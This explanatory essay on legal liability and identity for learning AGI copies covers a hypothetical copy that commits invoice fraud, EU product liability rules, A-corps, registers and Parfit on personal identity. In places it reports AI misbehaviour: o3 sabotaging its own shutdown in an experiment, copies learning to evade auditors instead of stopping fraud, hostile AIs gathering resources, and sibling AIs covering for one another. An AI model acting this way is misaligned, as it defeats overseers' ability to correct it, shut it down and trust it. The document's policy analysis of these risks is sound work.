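In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody would be responsible for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control its behaviour well enough. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for bad design and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns in use can acquire rules that its maker never wrote and its operator can't inspect. If neither could have foreseen or prevented what it did, blaming them would be unfair, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered every case.

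One reply is that he asked for too much foresight. Anyone could have predicted that an unsupervised system that learns from profit might cheat, even if nobody could have predicted this particular invoice. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the legal version of this argument in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, rather than exactly how it would happen. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk, and a company can't use it as an excuse. They also cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

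Other philosophers argue that people can answer for what the machine does. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people usually set such machines' goals and can stop or change the machines, so those people are responsible much as a manager is. His argument fits the broker well, but it would fit less well if copy 417 ran ten times faster than its manager could read. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people can decide in advance who will answer for the technology.

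These replies work well when someone was careless. But in the table, 3 in 100 duplicates invented a charge even at a broker that checked invoices. Among 1,000 copies working for such brokers, about 30 would do so, and perhaps no person would deserve blame for any of those charges. A law could still make someone pay, but John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that payment might not satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished. He called this a retribution gap and worried that these people might look for a scapegoat.

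The copy might respond to punishment, since a brain-like AGI would learn from reward. However, a copy that loses reward after an auditor finds its fraud could learn to avoid auditors rather than to stop committing fraud.

### What the EU's new product rules cover

The Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products even if they were careful. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. The directive determines who pays after a changed product hurts someone, while the rules on approval before sale determine whether the change requires a new assessment.

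Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to its introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This largely closes Matthias's gap for compensation, but not for blame.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't do so if the defect came from software or machine-learning algorithms still within their control, and a manufacturer that can send updates still has control. If the developer of copy 417 kept the ability to update it, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying the copy was safe in January.

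If continuous learning substantially changes a product, the directive treats it as newly supplied when the change happens, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. When someone outside the manufacturer's control makes a substantial change, that person can become liable as the manufacturer. The broker gave copy 417 its experience, but it's unclear whether this counts as making the change. A developer that could still update the copy would probably remain liable either way.

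None of this would help the furniture importer, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. If copy 417 had instead reported a forklift inspection that nobody carried out, and the forklift had then crushed a worker's foot, the worker could claim.

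The worker would normally have to prove that the copy was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, the worker would only have to show that both were likely, and the developer could then try to prove otherwise. The developer might also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak if simulated careers like those in the table were already standard practice. EU countries can also restrict it for some kinds of product.

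ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction between injury and lost money for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. It adds that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes. For a fraud like copy 417's, the contracts between developer, broker and client may therefore matter more than the directive.

The EU's new product liability rules cover only products that companies first sell or start using after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national laws. A copy sold before then would start under the old rules but might come under the new ones if learning later changed it substantially.

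Some countries aren't ready to apply the EU directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had consulted on a draft law until 12 November but hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. If Austria still hadn't done so when the forklift accident happened, the worker in Vienna would probably have to rely on the old law, and might be able to claim against the state for the delay.

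The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but later withdrew it. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. EU lawmakers disagree about AI liability rules. In Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, one Green MEP compares harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which we would never call innovative.

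### Thin and thick identity

A victim can use any of these rules only after finding out which AI acted and whose it was. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection to that network.

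Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, distinguish two kinds of identity the law needs for AIs. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity divides AIs into separate agents, each with fairly stable and coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the one that acted. They think the law needs thick identity because a human owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. Similarly, when a shop employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent it.

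They explain thick identity with twins called Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's crimes and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. But if each twin is content as long as either succeeds, Anna would happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law would have to punish both to deter either.

On their first day, copy 417 and the other copies of the AGI want the same things and may not care which of them gets the credit. After eight months of learning in different firms, they could be rivals. The number of agents the law should count could therefore rise as the copies learn.

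### A company for every agent?

To provide both kinds of identity, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and a public register would list its owners.

An A-corp would act through a secret digital key. The AI that held the key could issue limited passes to others, such as a pass for purchases of up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check a pass against the register in a fraction of a second. If the broker had put copy 417 in an A-corp, the importer could use the signature on the copy's invoices to identify the A-corp and its owner.

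The A-corp is also meant to sort AIs into coherent agents without anyone having to inspect their internal workings. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so an AI that controls an A-corp has reason to share the key only with AIs that want the same things. If it shares the key with AIs that want different things, the A-corp will waste its resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that avoid fines.

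They answer three objections:

- **AIs have no real desires or fears.** They reply that penalties need only change what an AI does, whether or not it feels anything.
- **A hostile AI could use an A-corp to gather resources while it waited for a chance to strike.** They reply that it would seek resources anyway, and that courts could see and seize what an A-corp owned. Other A-corps would also have reasons to defend the system they traded in. They don't claim that this would solve the whole problem.
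- **A-corps could put much of the economy in AI hands.** They expect AI to play a growing part in the economy with or without A-corps, and say that governments could tax A-corps and restrict what they do.

The last objection is already part of a political dispute. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The inventors of the A-corp reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the danger comes from personhood without identification. They criticise the bill for making the companies liable without requiring the registers, keys or owner disclosure that victims would need to find them.

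A-corps could still be poor at deterring fraud. If only 20% of frauds come to light, a €200,000 fraud stops paying on average only when getting caught costs at least €1 million, because 0.2 × €1 million = €200,000. An A-corp with €500,000, including the proceeds, couldn't pay that. Losing all its future business would add to the deterrent, but perhaps not enough. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects the owners' other property. Courts could make exceptions for owners who left an A-corp with too little money. Arbel and colleagues are also open to stricter rules if they prove necessary.

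Competition between A-corps wouldn't necessarily favour honest ones either, since undetected fraud also brings in money. And separate A-corps might not work for copies that still shared their goals. If copy 417 cared only that some sibling succeeded, it could send its money to a sibling's A-corp and let its own fail, much as Anna would for Betty.

### Identifiers, registers and learning histories

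Simpler proposals would label AIs without making them companies. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also lets people look up information about other 747s. Blycha and colleagues want a register that ties every AI agent, including copies that agents make of themselves, to at least one legally responsible person or organisation. They point out that today's technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

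A register of copies that learn would need a permanent number for each copy and the hash of every saved state. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and software companies often use it to identify files. A copy's hash would change if the copy stored a single new fact, so the register would need the permanent number to identify the copy over time. The saved hashes would let a court check whether anyone had altered the evidence. The register could also list each copy's parent state, employers, resets and merges.

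Those records would show where copy 417 came from, but investigators would need the saved states to find out why it changed. A system with a trillion 16-bit weights fills two terabytes, so saving 1,000 copies every month would take 24,000 terabytes a year, which a large company could afford.

A full log of everything the copy experienced would raise harder problems. It would contain clients' private business, or patients' records if the copy worked in a hospital. Investigators might not even be able to reproduce what happened from it, because if learning is chaotic, tiny rounding differences could make the replayed copy develop differently. Regularly saved states would be better evidence, along with a detailed log of the period when the copy changed most.

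The Product Liability Directive gives developers some reason to keep such records. Courts must presume a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product can't log its operation as the law requires.

### Which copy is the same agent as the original?

Registers could record that 1,000 copies came from one original, but not which of them, if any, is the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a human version of this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into the body of one of his two brothers, whose own brains had failed. Both people would wake up with his character and seem to remember his life.

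Parfit argued that he would survive if only one transplant worked, so it would be odd to say that a second success killed him. But he can't be both people, because they are two different people, and there is no reason he would be one rather than the other. He concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of links of memory, intention and character between earlier and later selves. Someone can have these links to more than one later person, and the links can be stronger or weaker.

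On this view, every copy is a full successor of the original on its first day, and the question of which one is really the original has no useful answer. If the original lied to someone during its upbringing, all 1,000 copies have an equal connection to that lie. But copy 417 committed its fraud after the copies separated, so the other copies have no such connection to the fraud.

Parfit also thought that a convict might deserve less punishment if few psychological links remained between him and the person who committed the crime. If another year of learning transformed copy 417, there would be less reason to blame it, supposing there ever was any. The broker would still owe just as much, because it would still be the same company.

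The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that AI systems have one natural unit of identity. He named *The Pando Problem* (2025) after Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. Each trunk is an individual in one sense, since cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also one organism. With an LLM, the individual could be a single conversation, the model, a family of models, a character that several models can play, or even a loose collective of AIs with similar training.

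Copies of a brain-like AGI would be easier to count than conversations with an LLM, because each would have its own weights, memories and history. In that respect they would be more like people. But two copies could still be the same in some ways and different in others, as the table shows for copy 417 and a sibling at another firm.

| What they might share | First day | After eight months | Why it matters |
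|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Yes | Yes | They may have inherited the same fault |
| Weights | Yes | No | A test of one may not apply to the other |
| Memories | All | Only those from before copying | The sibling may know nothing of the fraud |
| Reward function | Yes | Yes, unless someone edited it | It may push both towards the same fault |
| A stake in each other's success | Depends on their goals | Depends on their goals | They may cover for each other |

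We have a little evidence about how today's models treat the last of these. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. The models may also have been reacting to the more dramatic wording, which included a warning that they would never run again.

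Siblings might also cooperate without any plan. Kulveit asks readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the same brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do. He expects AIs with similar training to predict one another well too, and perhaps to coordinate without communicating. An investigator should therefore be wary of asking a sibling to judge copy 417.

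A reader of Kulveit's post suggested that if AIs aren't clear individuals, people should worry less about whom to blame and more about designing systems that produce better results. That may be right about blaming the AI, but the importer would still need someone to repay the €200,000, and companies might have less reason to design better systems if they never had to pay.

### Does a fault in one copy justify recalling the others?

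Recalling copy 417's siblings could be a sensible precaution, but it can't be a punishment, because they did nothing wrong. Similarly, a doctor who finds an inherited disease in one twin will test the other without blaming either.

European law already accepts a similar argument for ordinary products. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's highest court reached this view in 2015 in a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Copies from one saved state are identical on their first day, so they form a production series. After eight months, a court would have to ask whether the fault came from what the copies shared or from what copy 417 learned alone.

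Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that copy 417 inherited its fault, in which case every sibling has it. Otherwise, each sibling has a 1% chance of having developed a similar fault. The chance that any given sibling is faulty is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 20.8%. If suspending a copy for a week costs €5,000 and leaving a faulty one at work would cost €200,000, suspending a copy makes sense whenever its chance of being faulty is above 2.5%. The developer should therefore suspend all the siblings at first.

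It could then test ten siblings at random. If the fault was inherited, a test that catches 90% of faulty copies would almost certainly find at least one. If all ten pass, the chance that any given remaining sibling has the fault falls to about 1%, and most can go back to work. Siblings with similar jobs and equally careless managers need separate tests, because they may have learned the same fault and a small random sample could miss them.

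A recall may be necessary even if every sibling passes. In the first table, the original almost never invented charges, but most of its duplicates did after eight months with a careless manager. Siblings could have the same vulnerability without yet showing the fault. Resetting them to the original would then only delay the problem, so the developer would have to correct the reward function in every copy or limit how long any of them could work without checks.

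Kulveit recommends checking whether a conclusion still holds under different ideas of what an individual AI is. The case for suspending and testing the siblings holds whether the law counts them as one agent or 1,000, because it depends on the causes they share.

### Who answers for a merged copy?

Suppose the developer now averages the weights of copy 417 with those of a sibling from a careful broker and sells the merged copy to a third firm, where the copy invents another charge. The developer bears the most responsibility because it chose to merge the copies and should have tested the result as a new system. The third firm is responsible for how it supervised the merged copy. The Vienna broker is less directly responsible, unless it hid the first fraud from the developer.

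The first fraud is simpler, because the Vienna broker still owes the money even if copy 417 no longer exists. If A-corps had owned the two copies and then merged, ordinary company law suggests that the surviving A-corp would take over the debts of both, as normally happens in a merger.

It is less clear whether the merged system is still copy 417. In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, Parfit imagined a man who hates red hair and always votes Labour merging with one who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. Parfit thought merging, like division, could preserve a person to some degree, so we needn't decide whether each man survives or dies.

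A merged AGI could likewise keep copy 417's knowledge of which charges clients never check, but be only half as willing to use it. Some merged LLMs have also kept specific harmful habits after losing most of their general misalignment. The developer therefore couldn't assume that merging had removed the fault.

If the developer had merged all 1,000 copies, investigators might struggle to tell whether copy 417 was to blame for the new fraud. They could repeat the merge without copy 417 and see how often the result still invented charges. This would work only if the developer had kept the saved states of all the merged copies. A register could require developers to keep these states for as long as victims can bring claims, which under the Product Liability Directive is normally ten years.
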